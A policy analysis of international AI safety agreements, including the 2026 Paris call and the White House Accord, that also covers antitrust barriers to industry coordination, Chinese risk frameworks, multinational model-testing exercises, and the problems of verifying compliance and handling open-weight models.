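The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories, and notes that the list is still open. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation.

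| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Nine on the Dutch list |
| Companies | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face and three others |
| Dangers named | Cyber, biological and chemical; unintended hacking | The same kinds of weapon, plus radiological and nuclear; cyber; loss of control |
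| Measurement | Companies will meet to establish standards | Signatories will develop common standards and methods, and publish results in one format |
| Capability thresholds | None | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

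The Paris call goes further on measurement than any of the earlier texts. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. This would let outsiders compare cyber results without first working out how each company reports them. It would help less with biological weapons, since many of those findings are sensitive.

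The call lets each country decide which safety standards apply. Signatories promise to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so companies in Canada and Japan could follow different standards and still meet the commitment. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

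Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, stages the Seoul ministers had not clearly covered. But the call does not state what would oblige a company to use them. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out that no international authority could order a shutdown either.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) exists in more than one version. In the Élysée's version and the one on the Dutch government's website, the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission may be only a drafting error, and the sentence creates no duty, but verification, which means checking whether others comply, is one of the hardest parts of any agreement.

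Critics have focused on enforcement, which the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up. The next opportunity may come in 2027, when the United Kingdom holds the G20 presidency and wants to use it to advance international standards.

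### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

American competition law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by rival companies to slow AI development, or to hold back models above a certain level, could count as a restriction on output.

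Antitrust law may not excuse an agreement between AI companies because its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint limit by saying that competition leads to unsafe models.

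The President's signature on the White House Accord would not necessarily protect them either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, the Court held that the companies were not immune just because officials had known about the scheme or tacitly approved it. An administration can choose not to sue, but state governments and private plaintiffs still can, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

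There are several possible ways round this, each with limits:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason. If they notify the government, it also limits damages to actual losses. But it generally does not cover agreements that restrict a member's own research outside the venture, which a joint slowdown would do.
- The Justice Department can issue a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. The letter doesn't bind other plaintiffs.
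- Under the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored and supervised by the government have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The President must first find that there is a threat to national defence or preparedness.
- Congress could create a specific exemption or impose the tiers itself. Companies would then be following a law rather than a private agreement, and they are free to lobby for one together.

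Amodei acknowledged the problem in September when he called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate. In a footnote, he suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they all promised to run AISI's simulated cyber attack 60 times on each new model and publish the results, this would probably be fairly safe, since each company would still decide for itself what to release. If they also promised not to release publicly any model that completed the attack, they would be jointly restricting output. Holland & Knight draws a similar distinction between jointly investing in safety research and jointly slowing development. Companies can therefore make some progress towards common tests on their own, but they probably need a government to standardise how they respond to the results.

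### China's frameworks

China has a national framework and a separate one from researchers, and they grade different things. The standards committee TC260 published the national AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely severe, based on how capable an AI system is, where people use it and how widely. American companies' thresholds mostly describe the model alone, so a moderately capable model that controlled a power grid might get a high Chinese grade without reaching any American company's threshold.

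The second framework is closer to the American ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published it in July 2025. It covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In each area, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks risk that the two organisations consider intolerable.

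| | Lower level | Upper level | Response at the upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow line: stronger safeguards, controlled deployment | Red line: intolerable risk | Suspend development, deployment or both |
| OpenAI | High: safeguards before release | Critical: new pathways to severe harm | Safeguards during development too; release still possible |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold: early warning | Critical capability level: heightened risk of severe harm | Countermeasures; release possible if the remaining risk is acceptable |
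| Anthropic (biological and chemical weapons) | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons | A strong argument that the risk is low |

The upper levels sound alike but have different consequences. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after placing it at Critical, whereas the Shanghai framework requires a halt for any model in its red zone. This doesn't prove that the Shanghai framework is stricter, because it considers the deployment setting and likely attackers as well as the model's ability, so a well-guarded Astra might fall in its yellow zone.

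The researchers tested models from several companies in 2025. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyber attacks. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI said much the same about GPT-5 a few weeks later. This is better evidence of common ground than the similar wording, because researchers in both countries had the same problem applying their thresholds.

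The framework's influence on China's commercial developers is less clear. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published company frameworks, none of them from mainland China, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul commitments.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers are converging. It lists four dangers that "nobody disputes": cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. This overstates the agreement, because OpenAI's framework and the American state laws leave out mass manipulation.

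The article also reports that TC260 has a tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations, similar to the American and South Korean reference points. The article supports an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence of unusual capability. The numbers would be easy to agree on because they are already in use. But, like California's threshold, the band would probably not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

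### What happened when several countries tested the same model

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). A network of national AI institutes followed in November 2024. Its founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, but not China. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris call gives it a role in making results comparable.

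The network's first exercise was a small pilot. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, for academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. These topics are far from the dangerous capabilities that thresholds cover, but choosing them meant that nobody had to share secrets.

In the second exercise, institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia tested two downloadable models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of a model's safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the grading also varied, because a language model's grades did not always match those of human reviewers.

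Grading errors alone could put a model on different sides of a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts in both English and Korean. An automated judge misses a tenth of them in English and three tenths in Korean:

English: 20% × 0.9 = 18%

Korean: 20% × 0.7 = 14%

If a shared rule required action at 15%, the English-speaking institute would conclude that the model had crossed the threshold and the Korean one that it hadn't, even though both had followed the protocol. Human checks on a sample of the judge's decisions in each language would reveal the problem, so a common standard would need to cover grading as well as the questions.

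In the third exercise, in 2025, the institutes turned to AI agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests of cyber abilities. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores, because they considered the methods immature. This was sensible, but it means the network's early exercises are better evidence that the institutes can work together than that they would judge a dangerous model the same way.

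### The United States and China

At the first AI summit in 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm but set no thresholds. They have rarely signed the same text since. Of the two, only the United States signed the Seoul statement, and only China signed the 2025 Paris statement.

The United States and China have reached one narrow agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without measuring any AI model's capabilities, because the principle concerns only who makes the decision.

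In May 2026 Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. As GCSP describes it, the plan had an aim but no stated capability level or test. In September Trump gave a speech rejecting a global scheme, which did not rule out a bilateral protocol but made a shared institution less likely. Neither government signed the Paris call in November.

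The focus on terrorists is probably the most promising part, because neither government gains if a small group makes a pathogen. Cyber attacks are harder to agree on, since both governments have reasons to want models that can break into computer systems. A rule that restricted customers' access but exempted intelligence agencies would be easier to accept, though it would not cover much of the danger.

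This is unfortunate, because biological weapons, the easiest danger to agree on politically, still lack a common test like the one for cyber attacks.

### Secrecy, verification and open weights

A country that wants to check a rival's tests must either get access to the model and run them itself, or give the rival the questions to run. The rival could then train on those questions, and questions about weapons might be dangerous to reveal. The two sides could instead each write half of a private test, run it at a neutral site and publish only the scores. That might work for a model on sale to the public, but it would be much harder for one that a company uses internally, since inspectors would first have to know that it existed.

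Amodei's September proposal would begin with evaluators who have employee-like access to companies and end with coordination with non-democratic governments. Holland & Knight notes that this last step would need verified compliance and international inspections. The inspectors would see valuable trade secrets, so a government might regard them as spies even if a company was willing to let them in.

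Models with downloadable weights are comparatively easy to verify because anyone can test them, but nobody can recall them or stop users from removing their safeguards. The developers in the Paris call "acknowledge" this risk but make no specific promise about it, and they also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research. A tier that prohibited downloadable weights would disadvantage some countries more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little because they keep the weights of their leading models private, while Mistral AI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of theirs. Mistral and the Chinese developers might see such a rule as an American commercial advantage presented as safety.

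Export controls can obstruct joint testing even among allies. Read literally, the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have barred even British or Japanese government testers from accessing the models. The Tribune's *Geopolitical conflicts, AI reshape global security* reports that the World Economic Forum cited the episode as an example of states trying to control technologies they do not hold themselves. An agreement on joint testing would need a standing exemption from such controls for other members' institutes, or one government could interrupt the tests when they mattered most.

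A government may also hesitate to announce that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, because rivals would learn what is possible and which company to steal from. That risk does not always prevent disclosure, as OpenAI showed when it publicly designated Astra as Critical. But OpenAI chose the threshold, the evidence and the date of the announcement. Under the institution that twenty countries proposed at the UN, a company's home government would have to accept that other states could call a meeting about the model.
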